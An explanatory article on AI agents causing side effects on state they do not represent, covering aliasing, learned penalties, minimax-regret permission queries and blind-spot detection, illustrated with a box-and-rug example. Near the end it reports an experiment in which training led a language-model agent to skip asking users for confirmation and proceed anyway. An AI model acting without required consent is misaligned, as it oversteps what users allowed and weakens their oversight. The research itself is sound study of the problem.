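# Side effects on state an AI agent does not perceive or represent

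## What it means for an agent to lack part of the state

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an agent causes that is not part of its task. For example, a robot pushing a box across a room might knock over a vase on the way. The side effect is negative if the user would object to it. Researchers have proposed many ways to make agents avoid negative side effects, and most of them penalize such changes while the agent plans. The penalty has to be based on something in the agent's own description of the world. If that description contains the vase but not the rug, the agent can be penalized for breaking the vase but not directly for dirtying the rug, because none of the quantities it computes refers to the rug.

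### States, features and penalties

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes an action. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, with penalties entered as negative rewards. The agent uses these to compute a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state, to maximize its expected reward. The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probability of each next state, so the agent would gain nothing by remembering how it reached the current state.

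Planners usually break a state down into features, each a single variable. The simplest features are true or false, such as whether a door is open, and *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) uses only this kind. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) study an agent that pushes a box around a 15-by-15 grid. They describe each state with four features: the agent's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. Each action takes 1 unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface does severe damage, scored as 10, and pushing it over another does mild damage, scored as 5.

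Their agent starts with no information about how bad each side effect is, so it has to learn a penalty for side effects to weigh against its task reward. It collects feedback, for instance from a person who approves or rejects its actions, or who interrupts and corrects them. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the penalty for every combination of state and action, including those nobody has commented on, and plans again using these predictions. The simplest way to use them is to subtract the penalty from the task reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead put the task first and let the agent reduce the penalty only if it loses no more than a fixed amount of task reward, because a user might prefer some dirt on the rug to a box that takes ten times longer to arrive.

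Other penalties measure change directly, and for these the designer has to choose a baseline, the state against which the agent's effects count as changes. The starting state is one candidate. Another is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing, which avoids charging the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. At each step the agent then maximises

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_t, b_t),$$

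where $r$ is the task reward, $b_t$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets how much the deviation counts. Some versions of $d$, such as those that use reachability or attainable utility, measure lost options rather than altered features.

### Representation and aliasing

The true state is everything about the world that matters to the outcome, whether or not the agent has access to it. The agent plans with a model that omits some of this. Its representation is a map $\phi: S \to \tilde S$ from the set of true states $S$ to the set of states in the agent's model $\tilde S$. Many true states usually map to the same model state. Two true states $s$ and $s'$ are *aliased* when $\phi(s) = \phi(s')$, and whatever differs between them is unrepresented state.

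*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive in a simulator containing no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car's model represents a situation with an ambulance nearby and the same situation without one as a single state, $\phi(s)$. The car should pull over in the first situation and keep driving in the second, but its policy takes $\phi(s)$ as input, so it must prescribe the same action for both. More practice in the simulator cannot supply the missing distinction.

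The same restriction applies to penalties. A learned penalty is a function of the represented state and the action, so it gives an action the same value in two aliased states. A baseline penalty can only compare $\phi(s_t)$ with $\phi(b_t)$. If the agent has altered only unrepresented state, those two are identical and the measured deviation is zero, however large the real change. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of missing state on their box-pushing agent by removing the surface type from the penalty model's inputs, leaving only whether the agent was pushing the box. Such a model can learn one penalty for pushing and one for not pushing, so it must penalize pushing equally on bare floor and on a rug. This made the agent less able to avoid the side effect.

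Aliasing also undermines the Markov assumption. In a small example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the representation merges two true states that lead to different successors. What comes next then depends on how the agent arrived, which the merged state does not record. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early answers to this problem in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward). Whitehead and Ballard in 1991 had the agent identify and avoid aliased states, and Chrisman in 1992 gave it a short-term memory to tell them apart. Memory works when an earlier observation or action distinguishes the states, as in *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), where a software agent moves a file and the screen afterwards no longer displays the result. Memory does not help with the rug if none of the agent's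 observations ever registered it.

Much aliasing is harmless, and a useful model depends on it. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes a world with two doors, one to a room with a treasure and one to a room with a tiger. Inside either room, the agent represents its state only as "Dark", so the two rooms are aliased. This doesn't make the best policy any worse, because the agent can tell the doors apart before it enters.

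Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, states the general condition that a representation is adequate if, for every group of possible histories it lumps together, some single action is best for all of them. If a group contains two histories that call for opposite actions, and the wrong action incurs a loss of 1, the agent's expected loss within that group is at least $\min(p, 1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the two. This minimum is zero when the agent can be certain which history it is in, and one half when both are equally likely.

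The best action depends on which losses count, so a representation that is adequate for moving boxes quickly can be inadequate once damage to the user's rug also counts. Good performance on the task is therefore weak evidence that the representation is good enough to prevent side effects.

### Not sensed, not encoded, or not known to matter

Some state never reaches the agent's sensors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distances with laser light and registers three-dimensional shape but not colour. A robot that carries only lidar cannot tell a white rug from the same rug with a flat stain on it.

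Other state reaches the sensors but is lost before planning. An example is an accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. According to Cruise, which operated the robotaxi involved, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, misidentified the collision as a side impact, and pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, heading for the kerb as its procedure required. Exponent, which analysed the crash, found that the sensors were working and that the left wide-angle camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop (Carrier Management, 2024). The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Unlike the box-pushing agent, which has no category for surface types, a driving system presumably has a category for pedestrians but failed to apply it here. The effect on planning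 was much the same, because the planner chose its manoeuvre using a description of the street that did not include a person under the car.

In a third kind of case, the agent represents the change but has no information that anyone objects to it. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but has no reason to avoid making another. The robot lacks a fact about the user, which it can ask for, as the agent does in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018). Unrepresented state covers only what the agent does not sense and what it senses but does not encode, so it does not include the scratch.

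The repair depends on whether the agent's sensors miss the rug or its representation leaves it out. If the camera already records the rug, a designer can add a feature for it in software. If no sensor records it, the information has to come from new hardware or from somebody who can see the floor.

The survey classifies negative side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and observability. A side effect can be fully observable to the agent, partially observable or unobserved, generally depending on both the agent's sensors and its state representation. Saisubramanian and colleagues apply observability both to the side effect itself and to the conditions that trigger it. An agent could detect that it is on a rug but have no variable for the dirt it leaves there. If a person provides feedback, detecting the trigger may be enough, because the agent can learn to associate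 the rug with the penalty. An agent that has to identify harm unaided needs much broader knowledge of the world.

Most of the methods the survey reviews do not address unobserved effects. In the version published in *AI Magazine* in 2021, Saisubramanian and colleagues tabulate ten approaches. Six target observable side effects, and the other four have a blank entry, which means they are indifferent to whether side effects are observable. A blank is weak evidence that a method can handle unobserved effects. One of the four penalises the loss of ability to pursue auxiliary goals, and the survey describes that family of methods as assuming a representation good enough to measure the loss.

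### Why the model is never complete

Designers check that an agent's model contains what the task requires, but they have much less reason to include the rest of the environment. The model therefore tends to omit the parts of the state where side effects occur. Testing does not reliably expose these omissions, because an agent can dirty a rug and still deliver its box. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects like this, which do not interfere with the task, are typically hard to identify at design time.

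Two old problems in AI prevent designers from writing everything down. Nobody can list all the conditions an action needs in order to go as planned (the qualification problem) or all of its consequences (the ramification problem). Simulators have the same weakness because people build them too. When an agent learns its representation from data through deep reinforcement learning, the designer cannot specify in advance what that representation will contain, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out. Designers also leave details out on purpose because planning with the full model takes too much computation, which is the starting point of *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019).

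Deployment then puts the agent in settings its designers did not anticipate. The survey describes a robot vacuum cleaner that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess through the house. In South Korea, another robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor after mistaking it for dust. This is an example of aliasing, because the machine represented hair attached to a person and dirt on a floor in the same way, and the action suited to dirt was wrong for hair. According to the survey, the problem came to light only after the product reached Asia. Both machines had the legitimate goal of cleaning the floor, and a better statement of that goal would not by itself have enabled either one to identify what it was running over.

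### The box, the rug and the two routes

A simplified version of the box-pushing problem is enough to show what different remedies do. An agent must push a box to a goal along one of two routes, and it receives a penalty of 1 for each push.

| Route | Pushes to the goal | Pushes over the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 2 |
| Long | 6 | 0 |

Some users do not care about the rug. For those who do, Saisubramanian and colleagues assign a penalty of 10 to each push over it, the value they use for severe damage.

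The agent's representation has features for the box, a door and a vase, but none for the rug. It therefore omits both the trigger (whether the square under the box has a rug on it) and the effect (whether the rug is dirty). The box's position cannot replace the missing feature, because the agent may work in other rooms where the rug is elsewhere or absent. The agent's model of everything else is correct, including the lengths of both routes and the effect of each push on the box, the door and the vase.

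## Why questions about known features cannot reveal a missing one

An agent that is unsure whether its user would object to a change can ask. Zhang and colleagues worked out which questions it should ask when the user will answer only a few, and how it should behave until it has the answers. Their method can protect the vase and the door in the box-pushing example, but not the rug. No method that only asks whether the agent may change the features it already has can protect the rug.

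### Free, locked and unknown features

In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest path crosses a carpet and leaves it dirty. On other paths, the robot would have to move a box that might contain something fragile or open a door that the user might want closed. Users rarely have the time or foresight to say in advance which of these changes they would accept.

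The robot sorts its features into three sets. *Free* features are those it knows it may change, such as its own location, and *locked* features are those it knows it must not change. The rest are *unknown*, meaning the robot does not know whether the user considers them free or locked. The user has a complete list of free and locked features, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the part of this list the robot already has is correct.

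Until it learns otherwise, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. The best policy that changes only free features is called the *safely-optimal policy*. The robot can find it with linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The program chooses these numbers to maximize the total reward

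$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

One set of constraints keeps the values $x(s,a)$ consistent with the transition function. Another requires $x(s,a)=0$ in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value, so the robot may not open a door of unknown status even if it would close it right afterward.

### Choosing what to ask

Leaving every unknown feature alone can make the task slow, so it helps to ask permission to change some of them. Most features aren't worth asking about, so the algorithm finds the ones that are by planning repeatedly under different assumptions about which features are locked. A policy is *dominating* if it is the best under some combination of permissions. An unknown feature is *relevant* if at least one dominating policy changes it.

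With nothing locked, the robot's best path crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. With the carpet locked, the best path moves a box and opens a door. If that box is locked as well, the robot moves a different box and opens the same door. If both boxes are locked, it walks around them and opens the door. The relevant features are therefore the carpet, two boxes and one door. The example also contains a third box and another closed door, but the robot's best path would not touch them under any combination of permissions. The four relevant features can be locked in 16 combinations, and a pruning rule lets the algorithm skip 11 of these.

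Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the robot may interrupt the user once, to ask about $k$ features. Let $\Phi_?$ be the set of unknown features, $\Phi_q$ the features the robot asks about, and $\Phi_c$ the features the user would in fact allow it to change. The robot gains permission only for features in both $\Phi_q$ and $\Phi_c$, so after the answer it can achieve

$$u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi(\Phi_?\setminus(\Phi_q\cap\Phi_c))} V^\pi,$$

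where $V^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$, and $\Pi(L)$ is the set of policies that leave unchanged both the features in $L$ and those already known to be locked. The robot doesn't know $\Phi_c$ when it chooses its query. It therefore looks at the worst case, meaning the largest amount by which some other query $\Phi_{q'}$ of the same size could have turned out better. The *minimax-regret query* makes this amount as small as possible:

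$$\Phi_q^{*}=\arg\min_{\Phi_q}\;\max_{\Phi_{q'},\,\Phi_c}\;\bigl[u(\Phi_{q'},\Phi_c)-u(\Phi_q,\Phi_c)\bigr].$$

For example, suppose the robot can ask about one of two carpets. Crossing the hall carpet would give a total reward of −2, crossing the study carpet −3, and taking the path it already knows to be safe −10. If it asks about the hall carpet, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed the study carpet. The robot then gets −10 instead of −3, a regret of 7. If it asks about the study carpet, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed the hall carpet. The robot then gets −10 instead of −2, a regret of 8. It should therefore ask about the hall carpet, because the worst-case regret is lower.

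Larger queries are harder to choose. A greedy rule might ask about every carpet on the best path, but if the user forbids one of them, permission for the others may be of little use. In slides for a talk on the method, Zhang and colleagues give an example with three carpets and two questions in which the worst-case regret is 10 for the greedy choice and 1 for the best pair.

They tested the method in a simulated 6-by-6 grid with 10 carpets in random positions, over 1,500 trials. The robot started in one corner and the switch was in the opposite one. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot usually had a reason to prefer the carpets. It did not know whether it was allowed to dirty any of them. The left column and the top row never contained carpets, so at least one safe path always existed.

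Zhang and colleagues scored each query from 0 (as good as the minimax-regret query) to 1 (no use at all). Their algorithm and exhaustive search both always found a minimax-regret query, but exhaustive search became so slow that they report its running time only for queries of up to three carpets. The greedy rule often matched the algorithm on small queries and did worse on larger ones. Choosing carefully helped most when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

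These results are good evidence that the algorithm picks useful questions with a reasonable amount of computation, at least in small grids. The trials did not test missing features, because the robot's model included all ten carpets as features every time.

### Starting without a safe policy

The 2018 method improves on a safe policy that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has none, because every path to the switch would change something it has no permission to change. This robot starts with an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free. It asks about one feature at a time and uses each answer to choose the next question. It aims to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

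Suppose two paths lead to the switch. Both require opening the same door, and then one crosses a carpet while the other requires moving a box. The door is free with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box are each free with probability 0.6. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both paths at once. Starting with the carpet or the box takes 2.24, even though the user is more likely to say yes to those.

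The 2020 method generalizes this idea by preferring questions that make progress towards both possible conclusions. In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, it needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. It was also much faster to compute than the best strategy, which took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets. In the worst case the robot asks about every unknown feature and learns all of the user's permissions, but only for the features in its model.

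### Unknown permission and unknown variables

In the 2018 formulation, the agent "knows the complete MDP model" and lacks only information about what the user will allow. In the 2020 version, Zhang and colleagues assume that somebody has given the robot its features and that the user understands them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, count the first assumption as a drawback. The second is also a strong assumption, because a person may be unable to interpret questions about features that an agent has learned from data. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that how to represent such questions is largely an open problem.

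An "unknown feature" is a variable, like the scratch on the wall, that the agent represents but does not have the user's permission to change. The rug is not an unknown feature in this sense, because the box-pushing agent has no variable for it.

This makes a large difference to how the agent behaves before it asks anything. Suppose we give the box-pushing agent a feature for the rug but leave the permission unknown. It treats the rug as locked and plans to take the long route, which takes 6 pushes. If it can ask one question, it asks about the rug and switches to the short route if the user does not mind. Not knowing the user's wishes adds at most two pushes.

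The method protects unknown features by excluding every state in which one of them has changed. Without the rug feature, the agent's model represents a clean rug and a dirty rug as the same state, so the constraint cannot exclude states in which the rug has become dirty. In that model, pushing the box over the rug changes only the positions of the box and the agent, both of which must change for the task. The agent therefore takes the short route over the rug even when every unknown feature is locked.

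This agent also has no reason to ask questions. Its best policy with nothing locked is the short route, which doesn't change the door or the vase. No unknown feature is relevant, so the algorithm stops after planning once, with a policy that is optimal and safe according to the model.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* emphasizes that side effects are judged by changes in the real world, so the dirty rug is a side effect even though the agent's model cannot predict it. The safety guarantee of Zhang and colleagues holds for changes to represented features, but it extends to the real world only if those features include everything the user cares about.

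### Two users the questions cannot separate

A more thorough agent could ask about every feature it represents, relevant or not, and still learn nothing about the rug.

Two users, Ana and Ben, agree about everything except dirt on the rug, which only Ana minds. Both want the vase left where it is and are happy for the agent to open the door and move the box. A feature query asks whether the agent may change one of the features in its representation. If each user answers truthfully, says nothing more, and bases the answer only on how they feel about that feature, Ana and Ben will give the same answer to every feature query.

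The agent may choose each question in light of earlier answers, so we also need to check that its conversations with the two users are identical. Let $h_n$ be the record of the first $n$ questions and answers. Before the first question, the record is empty for both users. If $h_n$ is the same for both, the agent asks both the same next question, because it chooses that question based on $h_n$. They give the same answer, so $h_{n+1}$ is the same too. By induction, the records are identical however many questions the agent asks. If it chooses its questions partly at random, the same reasoning applies to each possible outcome of the random choices.

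The agent bases its policy on this record, so it must follow the same policy for Ana as for Ben. Carrying out the policy doesn't reveal the difference, because the agent passes through the same represented states whether or not anyone minds about the rug. Ana and Ben would also agree on the finer questions that Zhang and colleagues discuss, such as whether the robot may open a door provided that it closes it later.

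However, the best route is different for each of the two users. The table gives each route's total penalty for each user, counting 1 for each push and, for Ana, another 10 for each of the two pushes over the rug. Regret is how much higher a route's penalty is than that of the best route for that user.

| Route | Cost to Ana | Ana's regret | Cost to Ben | Ben's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
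| Long | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

An agent that always takes the long route guarantees a regret of at most 2. It can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it takes the short route with probability $p$, the expected regret is $18p$ for Ana and $2(1-p)$ for Ben. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $p=0.1$, where both are 1.8. No strategy that relies on feature queries alone can guarantee a lower regret. A single question about the rug would reduce the regret to 0 for both users.

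An agent that is unaware of the rug does much worse than 1.8. In its model the routes cost 4 and 6, so it has no reason to choose at random and takes the short route every time. This is ideal for Ben, but it leaves Ana 18 worse off, ten times the best possible guarantee.

The difference grows with the severity of the damage. Suppose the short route has a regret of $R$ for Ana. The best random mixture then guarantees

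$$\frac{2R}{R+2},$$

which is below 2 however large $R$ becomes. With the milder penalty of 5 per push, for instance, $R$ is 8 and the guarantee is 1.6. Someone who knows about the rug but cannot ask about it never has to lose more than the cost of the detour. An agent that doesn't know about the rug loses the whole of $R$.

Someone who knew about the rug could also choose a route without asking anyone, by estimating how many users are like Ana. If a fraction $q$ of users mind the dirt, the short route has an average regret of $18q$ and the long route $2(1-q)$, so the long route is better whenever more than one user in ten minds. The agent cannot make this calculation because it has no variable for the rug and so cannot estimate $q$.

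### When the answers carry more than the question asked for

The proof depends on Ana answering only what the agent asks. In an ordinary conversation she might well add, "and please keep the box off the rug". Her answer would then differ from Ben's and mention something the agent has no variable for.

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, design an agent that can learn from an expert about variables it does not know exist. In one example, an agent prescribes a drug and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient carries a newly discovered genetic trait. The agent had no variable for the trait, so it could not have asked whether the patient had it. But when no reward function over its known variables fits the rewards it has received, the agent can ask an open question, such as which other variable affects the reward.

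A question about a known feature can still reveal a missing one if the answer is not restricted to yes or no. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), the agent can ask an expert what a given variable affects, and the expert prefers to name something she believes the agent is unaware of. If our agent asked Ana what the box's position affects, she could mention the rug.

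These methods depend heavily on the expert. Innes and Lascarides assume an expert who knows the true model, cooperates fully and never makes a mistake. They then prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls below the level the expert tolerates, provided that every variable affects the best policy. In one of their simulations, a robot has to fetch coffee and gets wet if it is raining and the robot has no umbrella. The robot starts out aware of one of six variables and one of four actions. With the standard expert, it learns the optimal policy. A more tolerant expert never tells the robot that it can pick up an umbrella, because the robot is already performing well enough.

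The agent also needs a reason to ask the open question. In the method of Innes and Lascarides, that reason is a reward the agent cannot explain. The box-pushing agent receives −1 for each push whether or not the box is on the rug, so it can explain all its rewards. It has no reason to ask unless Ana's displeasure affects the reward.

Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words, so a fixed list of features does not limit what they ask. Evidence from *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) suggests that they are much better at asking for something they know they lack. The experiments used simulated users and hid parts of what they said from the agent. When the hidden part was a value such as an order number or an e-mail address, one group of agents asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of these gaps closed, mostly because the user repeated the value. But lost values accounted for only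 about one point of a 12.7-point difference in test performance. The agents did not learn which requirement of the task was still open, either by asking more questions or by practising with less forthcoming users. An agent that handles orders can notice a missing order number because it knows that every order has one, but it has no such cue for a requirement it has never considered.

Training can also make agents less likely to ask for permission they know they need. In the same experiments, before training, a 4-billion-parameter model asked again 74% of the time when the user's "yes" was hidden and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with users whose messages arrived in full, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final contents of a database, so skipping the confirmation did not lower it.

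### Correlations, places and actions

An answer about one feature can also be evidence about another. Zhang and colleagues rule this out for simplicity by assuming that permission to change one feature is independent of permission to change the rest. But real users who are protective of a vase may well be protective of a rug too. Suppose one user in ten minds dirt on the rug, and nine in ten of those users also want the vase left alone, compared with one in ten of the other users. A designer who knew this could have the agent ask about the vase and take the long route whenever the user wants the vase left alone. The average regret would fall from 1.8 to 0.36.

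This would not improve the worst case, because a user who cares about the rug but not the vase gives the same answers as one who cares about neither, and she still loses 18 under the designer's rule. The agent also could not have come up with the rule by itself, because it treats an answer about the vase as information about the vase alone. Someone has to supply the connection between the vase and the rug, or the agent has to learn it from earlier users' complaints.

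The rug might usually be found near something the agent represents. If the rug always lies around the vase, a rule against pushing boxes near the vase protects both. The rule won't protect the rug in a room where the two are apart.

Users can also protect the rug by restricting where the box may go. Zhang and colleagues mention that a user might allow only certain changes to a feature, such as moving a box only a short distance. Ana could use such a restriction to forbid the box on the squares that the rug covers. Ben would not, so their answers would differ even though both concerned the box's position, which the agent represents. But Ana would have to raise this herself, because the agent treats the box's position as free to change and has no reason to ask about it. The restriction would also become wrong if somebody moved the rug.

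Feedback on the agent's actions distinguishes the two users even if neither mentions the rug. If the agent needs approval for each push, Ana will refuse the first one that would move the box onto the rug, and Ben will allow it.

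## Detecting from feedback that a feature is missing

Suppose Ana watches the agent work and approves or rejects each push. She approves a push over bare floor and rejects the next one, which would move the box onto the rug. The agent learns a penalty that depends only on whether it is pushing, not on where the box is, so in its data Ana has approved and then rejected the same action in the same state. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such signals conflicting. The conflict is the only evidence of the rug in the data, and the agent can either average the signals or treat the conflict as a warning that a feature is missing.

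### What averaging does to the penalty

Say Ana gives feedback on every push along both routes, ten in all. Two cross the rug and have a penalty of 10, and the other eight have a penalty of 0, so the average is 2. If a regression model minimizes squared error and its only input is whether the agent is pushing, it will predict 2 for every push.

| Route | Pushes | Predicted penalty | True penalty |
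|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Long | 6 | 12 | 0 |

The learned penalty ranks the routes in the wrong order, so the short route looks better on both time and damage. Allowing the agent some extra time to avoid side effects therefore doesn't help.

More feedback doesn't help either. Whatever penalty $c$ the model assigns to a push, it predicts a total penalty of $4c$ for the short route and $6c$ for the long one, so the short route looks better by $2c$. If Ana comments only on the short route, half of the pushes she sees cross the rug, and $c$ rises from 2 to 5, which increases the short route's advantage from 4 to 10. The larger the share of pushes she rejects, the more strongly the agent prefers the route she objects to.

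Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that their method extends to aliased states if the agent uses the expected penalty, which weights the penalty in each possible true state by that state's likelihood. This is the average calculated above. It is correct for a push picked at random, but it discards how many of a route's pushes cross the rug, which differs between the two routes.

### Feedback with and without the relevant features

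The main experiments on this problem come from the same 2022 paper and use five layouts each of the box-pushing task and a driving task. In the driving task, a car must cross a 15-by-15 grid. Each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, for a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback. In the ideal case, the agent asks about random state-action pairs and receives the exact penalty for each. With approval, it learns only whether an action is acceptable. A strict overseer rejects every side effect, while a lenient one rejects only severe ones. With corrections, a person watches the agent carry out its plan, stops it when it does something unacceptable, and names a better action. With demonstrations, the person performs the task, and the agent assumes its own plan causes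 a side effect wherever it differs from the demonstration. The agent can also explore in a simulator that reports penalties, choosing a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

When the agent had all the relevant features, most of these methods worked. Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the damage after 500 samples, while lenient approval did less well because it gave no information about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but unreliable even in large numbers, because the agent learned nothing about states the demonstrator never visited. All three exploration strategies found the harmful actions within a reasonable number of attempts. To avoid side effects entirely, the agent usually had to do no more than about 15% worse on its task. When the box could not reach its goal without crossing a surface where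 it caused damage, strict approval did worse, because it does not distinguish mild damage from severe.

Without the surface type, the box-pushing agent became worse at avoiding side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues also removed puddles and pedestrians from the driving agent's features, so that it could learn only from its speed, and it became worse too. Both agents became worse whether they learned from a person or by exploring.

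If the driving agent learns a penalty for speed, it can slow down everywhere and never splash anyone, an option the box-pushing agent lacks. But driving slowly everywhere doubles the cost of a route. If the cost may rise by only 15%, the car can drive slowly over about 15% of the route, and it cannot tell which part has the puddles.

### Giving up a useful action

An agent may stop using the penalized action altogether if it has an alternative that sacrifices little enough reward. *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (Pilone and Bucchioni, 2026) simulates a spacecraft that photographs another object in orbit. When the spacecraft stops thrusting, it drifts along a natural path and can keep taking pictures without using fuel. At each decision the agent can fly to one of 30 viewpoints or drift. Drifting usually leaves the spacecraft between viewpoints, and in one version of the experiment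 the agent's state cannot represent such a position.

A planner given this state computed its next manoeuvre from the last viewpoint it had flown to, although the spacecraft was no longer there. It entered the keep-out zone around the target in 32.5% of episodes. A reinforcement-learning agent with the same problem received penalties for collisions during training. Safe and unsafe drifts looked identical to it, so it learned to avoid both. It drifted in only 1.3% of its decisions and used 12.6 metres per second of fuel, measured as the change in speed the fuel can produce.

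By comparison, a fuel-aware planner drifted in 63% of its decisions and used 3.4 metres per second, or 6.8 when it was not allowed to drift. The learning agent therefore used more fuel than a planner that could not drift, although some of that gap may come from the difference in algorithms.

Pilone and Bucchioni prevented the collisions by adding a separate safety filter, which adjusts commands using the spacecraft's actual distance from the target and its closing speed. Entries into the keep-out zone fell from 33% of episodes to none in 2,000. The spacecraft already had the necessary information, but the state used for choosing viewpoints did not include it.

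### Using contradictory labels as a warning

Ramakrishnan and colleagues, whose driving agent could not represent ambulances, have the agent predict where it is likely to be wrong and ask for help there. They call a represented state $\tilde s$ a *blind spot* of the policy $\pi$ if the action the policy prescribes is unacceptable in at least one true state that maps to it:

$$\exists s \in S:\ \phi(s)=\tilde s \ \text{ and } \ A(s,\pi(\tilde s))=1,$$

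where $A$ is 1 if the overseer finds the action unacceptable and 0 otherwise.

By this definition, a single reliable rejection proves that a state is a blind spot, but not that a feature is missing. The action might be wrong in every true state that maps to $\tilde s$, in which case a better policy would fix the problem. The evidence for a missing feature is that a consistent overseer both approves and rejects the same action in the same represented state.

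Ramakrishnan and colleagues first combine the labels for each state, using an algorithm that estimates how often a blind spot produces a misleading approval and, with some kinds of feedback, how often a safe state produces a misleading rejection. A majority vote would hide the rare harmful cases, because approvals usually outnumber rejections. They then train a classifier to predict blind spots in unlabeled states. When the predicted probability is high enough, the agent asks the overseer what to do.

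They tested this in two simple video games. In one, an agent trained to catch falling fruit moves to a version where some of the fruit is bad, but the agent has no feature for the type of fruit. In the other, a bird has to fly between pipes, and flying high is dangerous near copper pipes, which the agent cannot tell from steel ones. The table shows the results for the second game with a lenient overseer, who objects only to serious mistakes.

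| How the agent learned when to ask | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best among the learned methods because the overseer intervened in the dangerous places the agent was heading for, which a demonstrator avoids. The review made matters worse because it marked the agent's actions in the early, still harmless states as acceptable, and the agent then flew on into danger without asking. Even with corrections, the agent earned far less reward than it would have by always asking.

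The classifier also depends on the strong assumption that blind spots correlate with features the agent already has. A car without a feature for ambulances may still represent a vehicle's size and colour. If the box-pushing agent represents only whether it is pushing, pushing itself is the blind spot, and the agent has to ask about every push. If rugs usually lay near vases, an agent that also represented the vase could ask less often.

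### Corrections that no known feature explains

A robot can also ask how well its known features account for what a person does. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, study a robot arm that carries a cup. The robot assumes that the person wants to minimize a cost $C_\theta$, a weighted sum of known features such as the distance from the cup to the table, and it has to infer the weights $\theta$. It models the person as choosing an input $u$, such as a push on the arm, with probability

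$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}.$$

$\beta$ measures how closely the person's behaviour follows this cost. At $\beta=0$ the person acts at random, and at large $\beta$ they almost always pick the lowest-cost option. Earlier methods fix $\beta$ in advance, so the robot must interpret every input as evidence for some set of weights. Bobu and colleagues infer $\beta$ together with $\theta$. If every choice of weights requires a low $\beta$, no weighting of the known features explains the input well.

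Suppose the agent in our example assumes that Ana wants as few pushes as possible, and she demonstrates the long route. With a cost of 1 per push, the model gives this a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2\beta}},$$

which is about 0.018 at $\beta=2$ and 0.5 at $\beta=0$. One demonstration therefore makes $\beta=0$ about 28 times more likely relative to $\beta=2$. The agent still doesn't know about the rug, but it has evidence that pushes are not all that matters to her.

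For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from wasted effort:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}.$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table will push straight down, so $u$ and $u^*$ are nearly equal and $\hat\beta$ is high. If they push mostly sideways, $\hat\beta$ is low, because much of that effort would be wasted if they cared only about the table.

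In one example, a person corrected a robot arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature was distance to the table. With a fixed $\beta$, the robot learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate. When it estimated $\beta$ instead, its weights changed little.

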